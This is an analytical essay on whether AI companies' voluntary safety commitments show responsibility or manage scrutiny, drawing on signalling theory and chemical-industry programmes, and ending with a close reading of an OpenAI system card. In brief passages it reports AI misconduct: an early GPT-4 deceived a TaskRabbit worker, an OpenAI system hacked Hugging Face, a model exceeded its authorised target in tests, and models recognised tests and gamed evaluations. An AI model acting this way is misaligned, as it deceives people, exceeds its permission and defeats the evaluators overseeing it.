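# Voluntary safety commitments by AI companies: evidence of responsibility or a way to manage scrutiny

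## What AI companies promise and publish about safety

Voluntary safety commitments are public promises by AI companies about how they will test, secure and report on their models, made when no law required them. Most come from frontier companies, whose models are at or near the most capable of their time. These include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI (now part of Elon Musk's SpaceX). Since 2023 these companies have published policies on dangerous capabilities, reports on individual models and some of their test data. They have also let outsiders try to break their models and signed pledges at the invitation of governments. Some observers take this as evidence that the companies are behaving responsibly, while others think the companies are managing scrutiny to avoid stricter oversight.

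### The practices

A safety framework is a company's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Most frameworks set capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which the company has promised to add protections or halt. Anthropic, for example, set one threshold at the ability to significantly help someone with an undergraduate science degree obtain and use a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. If tests show that a model can do this, the company has to guard the model more closely against theft and against misuse by users.

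The frameworks differ in what they commit companies to do. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, compares the twelve frameworks that companies had published by December 2025. All twelve include safeguards on how people can use a released model. Nine include conditions for holding back a release, and eight include conditions for stopping development.

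A framework covers a company's models in general, but companies also publish a system card (or model card) with an individual model to report its tests, risks and safeguards. If a company ran the weapons test just described on a new model, a reader would look in the system card for the result, some account of how the testers got it, and any protections the company then added. Some companies also publish risk reports, which are written arguments, with evidence, about how much risk their models pose.

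A score in a system card is hard to check without the test questions, the model's answers and the marking rules. Released evaluation data provides some or all of this material. Anthropic's biological testing of its model Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which METR describes, shows the difference this makes. One test used LAB-Bench, an open set of biology questions that anyone with access to the model can put to it. Another test was a trial that measured how much the model helped novices. An outsider who doubted the trial's result would have to recruit participants and repeat it, or trust the company's result.

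External red-teaming means attempts by people outside the company to make a model or its safeguards fail. Before a model is released, a virologist might spend a week trying to get it to explain a step in growing a pathogen, so that the company can fix the safeguards if it does. This work is done by individual experts on contract, government institutes, and third-party evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research, which test models or review companies' safety claims. These outsiders usually work on the company's terms. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for more rigorous outside checks, finds that access to non-public information typically comes through individually negotiated contracts that the public rarely sees, and that developers can substantially influence when an assessment happens, what it covers and what anyone publishes about it.

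Finally, an international pledge is a shared text that companies sign in front of governments. The main example comes from a summit in Seoul in May 2024, where sixteen companies agreed to publish safety frameworks, among other things.

### From model cards to state laws

The oldest of these practices, the model card, began with a worry about bias. In 2019 Margaret Mitchell, then at Google, and colleagues proposed short documents describing a trained model's purpose, how its makers had tested it and how well it worked for different groups of people. AI companies later adopted the format and expanded it, in some cases to hundreds of pages, to cover dangers the proposal had not addressed, such as weapons and AI systems escaping human control.

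Governments became involved in July 2023, when the Biden administration secured promises from leading AI companies, including outside red-teaming and public reports on new models. The White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* states that the companies intended to keep these promises "until regulations covering substantially the same issues come into force". Two months later Anthropic published the first safety framework, following a concept METR had introduced that year.

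At a summit hosted by the United Kingdom at Bletchley Park in November 2023, twenty-eight countries and the European Union agreed on a declaration about the risks of frontier AI (UK government, 2023). Ten companies joined governments in a session on safety testing, and the chair's statement, the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), recorded their agreement that it was important to work together. Britain and the United States also created the first government institutes for testing advanced models. The British institute is now called the AI Security Institute, and the American one, renamed twice, is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

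The Seoul summit followed six months later, and four more companies signed its pledge afterwards. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) reviews the science, with advice from more than thirty countries and international bodies. It found that, as of February 2026, most efforts to manage AI risk remained voluntary, but a few jurisdictions had begun to turn some of the practices into legal duties.

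California requires large frontier developers to write, publish and comply with a safety framework. New York has also passed a law. In July 2026, Illinois became the third state to do so and the first to require a yearly independent third-party audit, according to Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*. In Europe, companies can sign a Code of Practice under the EU's AI Act that covers many of the same subjects.

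On 29 September 2026, the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia, OpenAI's president, and Elon Musk signed an accord with President Trump. They agreed to set up internal controls over their models, have an external auditor assess those controls, and form a board committee to review the auditors' reports. Trump called the accord "morally binding". The first deadline followed in December. Stan (2026) reported in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the six companies are to hire their auditors by the end of that month, but that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

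As of December 2026, AI companies' safety practices are partly required by law and partly voluntary. A large developer covered by California's law must publish a framework and follow it, but the developer writes the framework. The three state laws also cover transparency and incident reporting, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), so some of what companies put in system cards is a legal matter. Companies still largely decide which tests a card describes and in what detail. The September accord and the release of evaluation data remain voluntary. Outside scrutiny is also voluntary under state law for now, because the audit duty does not start until 1 January 2028, according to *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), a summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine.

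### Two readings

On a favourable reading, these practices inform outsiders and bind the company. Without them, a legislator or a customer would know almost nothing about how a model behaved in testing. No regulator enforces a purely voluntary framework, but employees can quote it in an argument over a launch date, and journalists can compare it with what the company did. The UK government made a version of this case before the Bletchley summit in *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023), reasoning that publishing safety policies would let companies learn from each other's practice and could raise public trust.

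Some company conduct fits this reading. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies released models in 2025 with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. That is roughly how a framework ought to work, since the companies accepted some cost and inconvenience because of an uncertain test, without waiting for proof of harm.

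The unfavourable reading starts from the fact that the company picks the thresholds and tests, decides what to publish, and in most cases judges for itself whether it has kept its word. Brundage and colleagues liken this to companies "checking their own homework" and think outsiders are right to be sceptical, given how the approach has turned out in other industries. If the publications nonetheless reassure people, the company gains legitimacy (others' belief that its conduct is proper) without giving up much control, and legislators feel less pressure to act. Critics use the term "safetywashing" for presenting something as a safety achievement when it does little for safety.

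The September 2026 accord offers much support for the view that voluntary commitments are a way to manage scrutiny. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) pointed out in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that the companies were already taking some of the steps in it or had promised them before. The White House announced no means of enforcement. In *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, Duball described the accord as a stopgap for federal legislation, which Trump opposes and on which Congress is deadlocked. Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society, told reporters that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between companies would reduce the harms. However, the signatories wrote that it might make sense, over time, to codify the same steps in law.

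Voluntary safety commitments may be both evidence of responsibility and a way to manage scrutiny. The 2023 commitments, for example, last until regulation arrives. A hopeful reader might see this as a temporary step towards law, while a suspicious one might see an arrangement that suits the companies for as long as no law comes. The wording fits both readings, and only later events can provide evidence for one over the other.

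*Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, explains that auditors in Illinois will similarly check whether each company complies with its own published standards. The audits give legal force to frameworks that were once voluntary, as their defenders hoped, but they also confirm the critics' fear that each company would write the standard it is audited against.

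A company's motive for publishing a safety framework does not determine whether it will follow it. A company might publish one only to calm legislators, then find that its staff take it seriously. Another that wrote its framework sincerely might drop the burdensome parts when a competitor pulls ahead.

### Promises, conduct, trust and safety

Much of the disagreement comes from treating four things as one: publishing a promise, keeping it, earning trust for it, and making AI systems safer.

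Publication is the easiest part of a safety commitment to verify, which is probably why people so often count it. Twenty companies had signed the Seoul pledge by December 2025, and METR could list twelve published frameworks. Both figures measure what companies announced, not whether the twelve with frameworks ran the tests on time or delayed a release because of the results.

Four major developers agreed at Bletchley to open their systems to testing before release. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024) cites a Politico report that three of them had still not given Britain's institute that access by late April 2024, nearly six months later. This breach was visible because the institute was expecting access. If a company quietly shortens an internal test, outsiders have no similar way to notice, because the company itself holds the evidence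 of whether it kept most of the promises in its safety framework.

The public may trust a company whose lapses it cannot see, or distrust one that has always kept its word. Brundage and colleagues therefore write of "well-calibrated" trust, meaning confidence in proportion to what a company has earned. They argue that transparency alone cannot produce such trust for the most capable systems, because many of the relevant details are confidential for good reason and the rest take an expert to interpret. A survey showing that system cards reassure people would measure public confidence and provide only very indirect evidence about the models.

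Safety is a further step again, because a company can keep a promise to the letter and gain little from it. Most frameworks depend on testing before release. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more commonly tell a test apart from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so that dangerous abilities can go undetected. A company could run every test it had promised, publish every result honestly, and still release a dangerous model in good faith. (The reverse also happens: a safeguard works just as well if nobody ever promised it.)

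OpenAI's position in late September 2026 shows how hard it can be to tell whether a published safety framework affects what a company does. OpenAI's framework included cybersecurity among the risks it tracked, yet an OpenAI system had hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. According to Duball's summary, *The New York Times* reported on 29 September that the company had ignored staff concerns about security months before the breach, and that executives had called for faster testing. The day before the report, OpenAI had halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns. Readers could cite the halt in the company's favour or the emails behind the newspaper's report against it. Neither the halt nor the breach establishes whether the framework prompted the halt or whether the company had followed it before the breach.

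## When a voluntary promise is informative: theory and the record of other industries

People outside an AI company usually have to judge how careful it is from what it does in public. Economists have worked out when that inference is sound, while sociologists and political economists have explained why a company might adopt the same practices for reasons that have little to do with care. These ideas can be tested in other industries, because chemical companies and other manufacturers have run voluntary safety and environmental programmes since the late 1980s, and researchers have compared the firms that joined with those that stayed out.

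### Signals and the cost of copying them

A signal is an action that reveals something about a company because a less careful company would not find it worthwhile to copy. Michael Spence introduced the idea in *Job Market Signaling* (1973), using education as the example. Employers cannot see how productive an applicant will be. But if productive people find it easier to earn a degree, many less productive people will decide that a degree is not worth the effort, so having one is evidence of productivity. In Spence's model, this works even if students learn nothing useful for the job.

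Suppose that two AI companies, one careful and one careless, look the same from outside, and that being believed careful is worth 10 to either of them. This reward could come through hiring and sales. In *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) expected a company with a better reputation for safety to attract the best staff and the most customers more easily. Now suppose that the companies could let outside evaluators spend a month with each new model. This costs the careful company 4 and the careless company 12, because the evaluators find more problems at the careless company and each one delays the release. The careful company invites the evaluators because it gains 6 overall, while the careless company would lose 2 and so does not. Observers can therefore tell which company is careful by checking which one invited evaluators.

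Suppose the reward for publishing a policy document is 10. If publishing costs the careful company 2 and the careless one 3, both come out ahead by doing it, and observers can't tell which is which. A more expensive practice can fail in the same way, because both companies would still adopt it at costs of 8 and 9. A practice is informative only if the reward covers the careful company's cost but not the careless company's.

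An outside check can make even a cheap document informative. Suppose an auditor catches the careless company with probability p and the fine for being caught is 20. Publishing then costs the careless company 3 plus an expected fine of 20p. Copying becomes unprofitable once 3 + 20p exceeds 10, so the auditor must catch a careless company more than 35% of the time.

That calculation assumes that the company keeps its reputation after the auditor catches it. If it also loses the 10 its reputation is worth, p only has to exceed about 0.23. With a fine of 5 and no loss of reputation, even certain detection would not deter the careless company, because 3 + 5 is less than 10. The auditor also has to be accurate about careful companies. If it wrongly fined the careful company half the time, that company would expect to pay 12, so it would stay out too.

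The example also gives both companies the same reward, which may be unrealistic. A careless company may have more to fear from journalists and regulators, so a good reputation might be worth 15 to it. It would then let the evaluators in despite losing 12 by doing so, and observers who took this as evidence of responsibility would be wrong. Something like this seems to have happened in the chemical industry.

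How much good a safety practice does is separate from how much outsiders can learn from it about a company. For example, a cheap test that every AI company runs might prevent an accident without showing which companies are careful.

### Legitimacy, decoupling and pre-emption

Sociologists start from legitimacy, and Mark Suchman's *Managing Legitimacy* (1995) distinguishes three kinds. Pragmatic legitimacy comes from the audience's own interests. A bank that buys access to an AI model might approve of system cards because they save its compliance staff some work. Moral legitimacy comes from a judgement that the company is doing the right thing. An academic might approve of a company for opening its models to critics, whether or not she gains from it. Cognitive legitimacy comes from familiarity. People get used to frontier companies having safety frameworks and stop asking what the frameworks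 do.

Signalling theory predicts that a signal loses its value once every company sends it, whereas Suchman's account predicts that a practice that brings cognitive legitimacy becomes more valuable as it spreads, because a company without it starts to look odd. Companies would then keep publishing documents that no longer distinguish them from one another. Suchman's account also predicts that audiences will disagree about the same act. A delayed release, for example, might please the academic and annoy the bank. All three kinds of legitimacy concern what people believe, so approval can't settle the normative question of whether a private company's authority over a dangerous technology is justified.

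John Meyer and Brian Rowan argued in *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977) that organisations adopt many formal policies because outsiders expect them, and that these policies often get in the way of daily work. One way to avoid this conflict is decoupling, which means keeping the formal policy for outsiders to see while daily work carries on separately. This can happen without anyone lying, as when a safety team writes a sincere framework but product managers set launch dates in meetings the safety team does not attend.

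Unlike the other theories, decoupling predicts that an organisation will publish readily but resist inspection, because inspection would expose the gap between what it says and what it does. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) cites a severe case from nuclear power. Research on Japan before the 2011 Fukushima disaster found that officials and operators followed formal compliance procedures while overlooking "uncomfortable knowledge" about safety. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) similarly describes much auditing and documentation of AI models as "risk-reduction rituals" that people carry out without considering how they lead to safe outcomes. Its argument draws on past industrial disasters and does not measure how often this happens at AI companies, but it suggests asking what a company did differently after writing a system card.

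Regulatory pre-emption means acting vontarily to prevent a stricter law from being passed. John Maxwell, Thomas Lyon and Steven Hackett modelled it in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (2000). Their model depends on campaigning for a law being expensive. Suppose a strict pollution law would be worth 10 to the people living near a factory, and a campaign that is sure to succeed would cost them 4. They would campaign, because they would gain 6 overall. But if the factory first makes voluntary changes worth slightly more than 6 to them, the law would add less than 4, which is not enough to justify the campaign. The factory avoids the law's remaining requirements, and the neighbours are no worse off than if they had campaigned and won.

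If campaigning cost 9, the factory could prevent a campaign with changes worth little more than 1. Pre-emption theory therefore predicts that voluntary effort will rise and fall with the threat of a law, a prediction none of the other theories makes directly. Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett found some evidence for this in American data on toxic releases, which fell more where more people belonged to conservation groups.

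Their model also differs from decoupling because the factory really does pollute less. That depends on the neighbours being able to tell what the factory has done. If they cannot, a promise that only appears to be worth 6 would also stop the campaign, and the company could pre-empt a law and decouple at the same time. People outside AI companies often cannot tell what the companies have done.

### Responsible Care in the chemical industry

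The most studied voluntary programme is Responsible Care, which the American chemical industry's trade association created in 1989. An accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, had killed thousands of people in 1984, and the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% to 14% between 1980 and 1990. According to Jennifer Nash, trade associations have imposed environmental codes on their members only in industries that citizens and governments distrust or consider unsafe.

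*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) describes how the programme worked. Every member of the association had to adopt its codes, which contained more than 100 management practices. The codes required a company to have a programme for reducing waste but did not say by how much, so a company could in principle comply by using less office paper. Companies assessed their own progress each year, and their chief executives signed the results. One of the association's board members called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and the association had never expelled a company for falling short.

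King and Lenox tested whether members became cleaner than other chemical companies. They used the annual reports of toxic emissions that federal law required from 3,606 facilities between 1987 and 1996, and gave more weight to more poisonous chemicals. They compared each facility's emissions with the amount expected for a facility of its size in the same part of the industry.

Companies that were dirtier than their peers were more likely to join, the opposite of what would happen if membership reliably signalled good performance. King and Lenox had expected this because dirtier companies had more to gain from the protection membership offered. A member that had an accident or faced a lawsuit could point to the programme as proof that it had followed accepted practice. King and Lenox compare such a programme to a "smoke screen" because it makes companies look alike when they might otherwise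 have responded to public pressure in visibly different ways.

Members also improved more slowly than non-members. The yearly gap was small, about a ninth of the standard deviation in companies' annual improvement. When King and Lenox compared companies with themselves before and after joining or leaving, they could not distinguish the effect from chance, partly because few companies changed status. They were therefore more confident that the programme had brought no extra improvement than that it had done harm.

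The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the period. After 1990, non-members' yearly rate of improvement rose by about 11 percentage points while members' rate barely changed. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have helped by directing public attention to the companies outside it. That would be a real benefit, although the programme was meant to improve its members.

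Such comparisons can mislead because companies choose whether to join. A company that joined because it was struggling to reduce pollution might have improved slowly whether or not it joined. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, tried to remove this bias using data from 3,278 plants between 1988 and 2001. An earlier version, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, explains the method with the chemical company Dow. Local pressure on a Dow plant in New Jersey might lead the whole company to join Responsible Care, but it would not directly change pollution at a Dow plant in Louisiana. Researchers can use the pressure in New Jersey to estimate how membership affected pollution in Louisiana.

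Membership in Responsible Care raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by an estimated 15.9% relative to comparable plants of non-members. Pollution at the average plant was falling by 4% a year, so the increase equals about four years of reductions. The estimate depends on plants within a company not passing cleaner technology to each other, which is more plausible for some processes than for others. Still, two studies with different methods did not find that Responsible Care reduced pollution, and the one that better accounted for self-selection found the worse result.

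The same researchers, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, reached a very different conclusion about accidents. Their slides, *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*, cover 2,963 plants over the same years. They counted accidents that killed at least one person or put three in hospital, and estimated that membership prevented about three such accidents a year for every 100 member plants, a reduction of 69%.

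This finding deserves some caution. Members had more accidents than non-members, at 1.59 a year per 100 plants against 1.12. The 69% comes from a statistical model, which estimates that members' plants would have had 4.31 without the programme. The result is significant only at the 10% level, a looser standard than researchers normally use, and there was no clear effect on fatal accidents. Matching members with similar non-members gave a smaller estimated reduction of 0.66 accidents per 100 plants. Both estimates still point to a reduction, which contradicts the view that Responsible Care was only for show.

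Finger and Gamper-Rabindran think costs and benefits explain the difference. A company that prevents accidents saves on insurance and legal claims, and it can often prevent them by getting senior managers to pay attention. The programme encouraged this by making chief executives sign reports and face their peers at regional meetings. Cutting pollution usually means buying new equipment, and the law did not regulate some of the pollutants, so a company might gain nothing by cutting those.

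Many critics thought Responsible Care's main weakness was the lack of an outside check. When Lenox's findings drew attention again in 2002, the industry replied that it had modernised the programme and added a mandatory security scheme with third-party verification (Duke Chronicle, *Fuqua study finds pollution problems*, 2002). From 2005 every member needed outside certification, which let researchers study what certification added.

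Third-party certification seems to have added very little. Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, compared members with non-members before and after the change, using data on 821 plants from 1996 to 2010. They found no statistically discernible effect on emissions. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, made a similar comparison of accidents at 1,136 facilities and also found no significant effect, though serious accidents are rare enough that the study could have missed a modest improvement. Even so, these results give reason to doubt that audits will fix a weak voluntary programme. In terms of the invented example, the certifiers may have caught too few careless companies, or the consequences for those they caught may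 have been too mild.

### ISO 14001 and promises of self-policing

ISO 14001 is an international standard for how organisations manage their effects on the environment. Like Responsible Care, it sets requirements for procedures but does not limit pollution. A facility reviews its environmental practices, assigns responsibility for them and plans how to correct problems. It can declare its own compliance, but the organisation behind the standard strongly encourages an outside audit. The best-known study of the standard had favourable findings.

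*Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance* (Potoski and Prakash, 2005) examined about 3,700 American facilities that fell under the Clean Air Act, roughly 4% of which had joined ISO 14001 by the end of 2001. It measured the share of months in 2000 and 2001 in which each facility was breaking clean air rules, adjusting for the facility's record in 1995 and 1996 and for the characteristics that made some facilities more likely to join.

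Potoski and Prakash estimated that joining cut the time a facility spent in violation by 7.7 percentage points, or about four weeks a year. The unadjusted difference was much smaller, with members in violation 11.4% of the time and non-members 12.5%. Most of the estimated benefit therefore comes from the adjustment for who joined, so the size of the estimate is only as reliable as that adjustment. They did find an effect in the same direction with several other statistical models. In their later book, *The Voluntary Environmentalists*, they reported that members also pollute less on average.

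ISO 14001 has some of the features of a signal. Setting up the management system and having an auditor inspect it cost between $25,000 and more than $100,000 per facility. An audit could also uncover violations that regulators might punish, which is a greater risk for a careless facility than for a careful one. Facilities that had broken the rules throughout 1995 and 1996 were among the least likely to join, but so were facilities with perfect records. Those in the middle joined most often. An observer could infer from membership that a facility was probably not among the worst, but not that it was among the best.

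It is hard to say why certification appears to have worked here and not in Responsible Care. Potoski and Prakash had no direct evidence on the cause, though they suspected that outside audits discouraged deliberate violations and that better management reduced accidental ones. They also studied whether facilities obeyed existing law, which the government enforced with inspections and fines, while the studies of Responsible Care mostly examined whether companies cut emissions further than the law required. Voluntary programmes may be better at helping companies obey existing rules than at making up for missing ones.

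Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, used records of American industrial facilities under the Clean Air Act from 1993 to 2003 to study which facilities improved after promising to police themselves. Facilities were more likely to follow through when regulators closely watched them and their competitors. They were also more likely to follow through if they had made the promise without an explicit threat of punishment.

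Signalling theory offers one way to reconcile these two findings, which can seem to conflict because the first favours pressure and the second does not. Almost any company will make a promise to escape a penalty, so a promise made under threat is weak evidence about the company. Surveillance works later, when keeping the promise becomes inconvenient.

Short and Toffel also found that facilities with poor compliance records were significantly less likely to keep their promises. Potoski and Prakash, by contrast, estimated a slightly smaller effect, 6.5 percentage points, among facilities with perfect records, which suggests that past offenders gained more from joining. The difference may be due to ISO 14001's repeated audits, which give a badly run facility more help and supervision than a promise does. But if Short and Toffel are right about promises without such audits, voluntary commitments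 are least reliable when they come from the companies that most need to change.

The wider literature is just as divided. Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013) list studies that found voluntary pollution programmes effective, others that found them ineffective and some that found them counter-productive. Researchers have disagreed even about a single programme, the US Environmental Protection Agency's 33/50 scheme, which asked companies to cut their releases of certain toxic chemicals by a third and then by half.

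### What the successful programmes had, and what AI companies have

In the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King lists features that more effective programmes tend to share. They rely on pressure from campaign groups or the threat of government regulation to discipline members, evaluate compliance clearly and impartially, often through third parties, and give members a forum for revising the rules. Governments can also give firms an incentive to join. Vidovic and Khanna (2011) describe a Mexican programme that let certified firms put off inspections and possible fines, while regulators in Japan and Europe have encouraged participation by threatening stricter rules.

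The nuclear industry is the main example of strong self-regulation. American nuclear operators set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations after the Three Mile Island accident of 1979, and King and Lenox cite the political scientist Joseph Rees's judgement that it was highly successful in reducing the risk of accidents. The institute twice gave its assessment of a member to the government regulator, which ordered a shutdown in one case. Rees called the regulator a "gorilla in the closet". This case study has no comparison group, so it is weaker evidence than the statistical studies, but it shows how an industry body can make a threat believable by reporting members to a regulator.

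Like the nuclear operators, AI companies are few, and a disaster at one would probably damage the reputation of all, so each has a reason to care what the others do. Yet Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, warns that such a shared interest also invites free riding, because a company can benefit from the industry's good name while others do the work. Regulation had reduced economic competition between nuclear operators, so restraint put them at less of a disadvantage. But AI companies compete hard over release dates, and a company that pauses may lose customers to rivals that don't.

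Outside evaluation of AI companies is growing, but so far it looks more like Responsible Care than like the nuclear institute. Under the September 2026 accord, companies choose their own auditors, and Illinois will have auditors check each company against standards the company wrote. Responsible Care's codes also let companies set their own targets, and certification did not noticeably improve the results. Auditors of AI companies may do better if they can examine models directly and publish what they find. If they can't, p in the invented example could stay low however many audits there are.

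The effect of AI companies' commitments is also hard to measure. King and Lenox could judge Responsible Care only because federal law made every sizeable facility, member or not, report its toxic emissions each year. They noted that a similar study would be almost impossible in many industries. AI has no equivalent figure, and a count of the incidents reported under the new state laws would leave out near misses and dangerous abilities that nobody has yet misused.

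The penalties for breaking a promise may be larger than they look. Kierans and colleagues argue that even voluntary standards can affect American negligence cases, where courts ask whether a company took reasonable precautions. They cite a 1932 case in which a court held a tugboat's owner responsible for lost cargo because the boat had no working radio receiver, even though most tugboats lacked one. By the same reasoning, an injured person could point to a safety practice that a company's competitors had adopted voluntarily. But a claim can succeed only if someone has suffered harm and can trace it to the company, which would be difficult after a biological attack in which a model had given some help, for example.

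The accident studies suggest that voluntary commitments by AI companies are most likely to change conduct when the companies themselves would bear much of the harm the commitments are meant to prevent. A company whose model is stolen bears much of the loss, as a chemical company does when its plant explodes, so it has a strong reason to keep a promise about security. But if its model helps someone make a weapon, it may bear only a small part of the damage, which puts it closer to the position of a chemical company deciding whether to cut emissions that no law limits.

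## System cards: how they are made and what they leave out

People who want to know how an AI company tested a new model usually start with its system card. The company chooses the tests, runs most of them and writes the card, so readers have to judge the company's choices as well as the results.

### Early, late and missing cards

The model cards that Mitchell and colleagues proposed in 2019 were short, but OpenAI's system card for GPT-4, from March 2023, ran to about 60 pages and dealt mostly with misuse and other dangers. It included some embarrassing results, such as an outside test in which an early version of GPT-4 got a worker on the odd-job site TaskRabbit to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep out bots, by pretending to have poor eyesight.

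Other companies did not always publish on time. Google released an experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published a model card about three weeks later. xAI released Grok 4 that July and took about six weeks to publish its card. Researchers can still learn from a late card, but customers have to decide whether to use the model before they can read it.

Laws now require some disclosure, though the EU and California rules mainly cover models trained with more than a set amount of computing power. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face that anyone can copy and run. All but two had a card, but only 376 had fields specifically about safety. Many safety sections gave a general warning, such as that the model "may generate harmful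 content", and described no tests. Among these 500 models, the more popular ones were no better documented than the less popular ones. The quality of documentation depended much more on who had developed the model, which suggests that demand from users does little to improve the cards.

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford and other universities run, gives major developers one point for each of 100 indicators they satisfy on what they disclose about building, testing and distributing their models. The average score rose from 37 in October 2023 to 58 in May 2024, then fell to 40 in December 2025, when IBM scored 95 and xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. The average may have fallen partly because the researchers had added harder indicators and assessed several companies for the first time.

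Five of the largest American developers scored in the middle of the index. The researchers suggested that these companies want to avoid the embarrassment of a low score but gain little from a high one. That fits Suchman's account of legitimacy, in which a company needs to look normal more than it needs to excel. The index also rewards companies for disclosing information whether or not anyone can use that information. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) points out that the purpose of each of the index's training data indicators is unclear.

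### How a company makes a card

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), released with the model on 3 September, is detailed enough to show most of the choices that go into making a system card. Under OpenAI's safety framework, staff look for three kinds of severe risk, then pick tests for each: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research.

OpenAI dropped several older tests for Astra, often for good reasons. In one, models had to work out which of five proteins would bind to a target. OpenAI retired it partly because some unfinished versions of the model had inferred from a setting whose name included "single_true" that there was only one right answer. Outsiders can look up the public tests in the card, such as ExploitBench, in which models try to turn known software flaws into working attacks, but they can't tell whether OpenAI ran other tests and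 left them out.

The testers next try to draw out everything the model can do. This is hard because companies train models to refuse dangerous requests, and a refusal can be mistaken for a lack of knowledge. OpenAI gave Astra 60 multiple-choice questions about the practical skills involved in making a biological weapon. It scored 63%, below the 80% that OpenAI used as a warning level. When OpenAI counted every refusal as a correct answer, the score rose to 90%.

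OpenAI used the higher figure, which was the cautious choice. For some other tests it used a "helpful-only" version of the model, which lacks the usual training to refuse and is not available to the public. Someone who put the same questions to the released model might mostly measure how often it refuses.

The company then compares the results with its capability thresholds. OpenAI calls the lower threshold "High" and the upper one "Critical". In biology, a model reaches High if it could give a novice meaningful help with a known threat. OpenAI based several of its warning levels on how well experts did on the same questions. Astra passed three of the four warning levels, so OpenAI treated it as High.

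A model reaches Critical in biology if, for example, it could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat. OpenAI had less evidence to work with here. It set three of its four warning levels partly by surveying 14 outside experts, and acknowledged that setting them was difficult. Astra scored below all four. In a test of predicting how well altered viruses would assemble, it scored 0.528 against a warning level of 0.600. Readers have no way to check that the danger begins at 0.600.

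OpenAI reached the opposite judgement on cyberattacks. It had said before the release that it would rate a model Critical if the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. According to the card, Astra broke into a widely used browser after 29 hours. Experts then noticed that this copy lacked some of the browser's normal protections, and Astra needed another 12 hours to defeat the official release. Irregular, a security company that also tested Astra, saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. OpenAI still rated the model Critical, which obliged it to add safeguards.

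Those safeguards are also tested with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's training to refuse. Astra refused 97.3% of the jailbreaks on high-risk biology, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, refused 5.8%. This comparison exaggerates the improvement because, as OpenAI explains, the attackers had designed the prompts to defeat earlier models. The 97.3% is more informative on its own, since half of the prompts came from an attacking system that OpenAI had not used in Astra's training.

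The published account of the safeguards is a summary of an internal report. OpenAI withheld some details because they could help attackers, which is sensible but leaves outsiders with less evidence than the people who approved the release had. An internal Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation, and OpenAI's leadership decides. OpenAI reports that its leadership found the safeguards sufficient, but not whether anyone in the group disagreed.

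The company also decides which results to publish and where. After an OpenAI system hacked Hugging Face, OpenAI built a test that gave models extremely hard hacking puzzles and an easier target that they were not supposed to attack. In its launch announcement, OpenAI reported that the older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had gone beyond its authorised target 48% of the time and that Astra never had. The figure for GPT-5.6 Sol is 55.4% in the system card, when the model reasons for as long as possible, and 59.6% in an appendix from 22 September, which gives results from an updated version of the test. Astra's figure is zero in all three, so the comparison still favours Astra, but someone who read only one would not know how much the older model's result varied. OpenAI also warns in the card that a zero on this test does not establish that Astra would respect limits elsewhere.

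### Tracing one conclusion to its evidence

OpenAI concluded that Astra did not reach the High level in AI self-improvement. In the April 2025 version of its framework, the company had defined that level roughly as helping OpenAI's researchers as much as a capable mid-career engineer assisting each of them would.

The evidence comes from five tests, which cover debugging research experiments, writing efficient code for OpenAI's own hardware, speeding up the training of a small model, improving an existing model, and machine-learning competitions. In its written discussion, OpenAI compares only the debugging result with a threshold. That test used 41 bugs from the company's own experiments, which had taken experienced researchers hours or days to fix. Astra scored 78.05%, which matches 32 bugs, and OpenAI reports that this was below its indicative threshold for High.

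A reader can't verify the conclusion because the discussion doesn't state the threshold or explain how OpenAI chose it. Each of the 41 bugs is worth 2.4 percentage points, so if the threshold were 80%, Astra would have crossed it by fixing one more. Even if the bugs were a random sample of all such bugs, a score of 32 would be consistent with a true success rate from about 63% to 88%. The appendix adds some confusion by describing Astra's result on this test as below Critical, which is the higher level.

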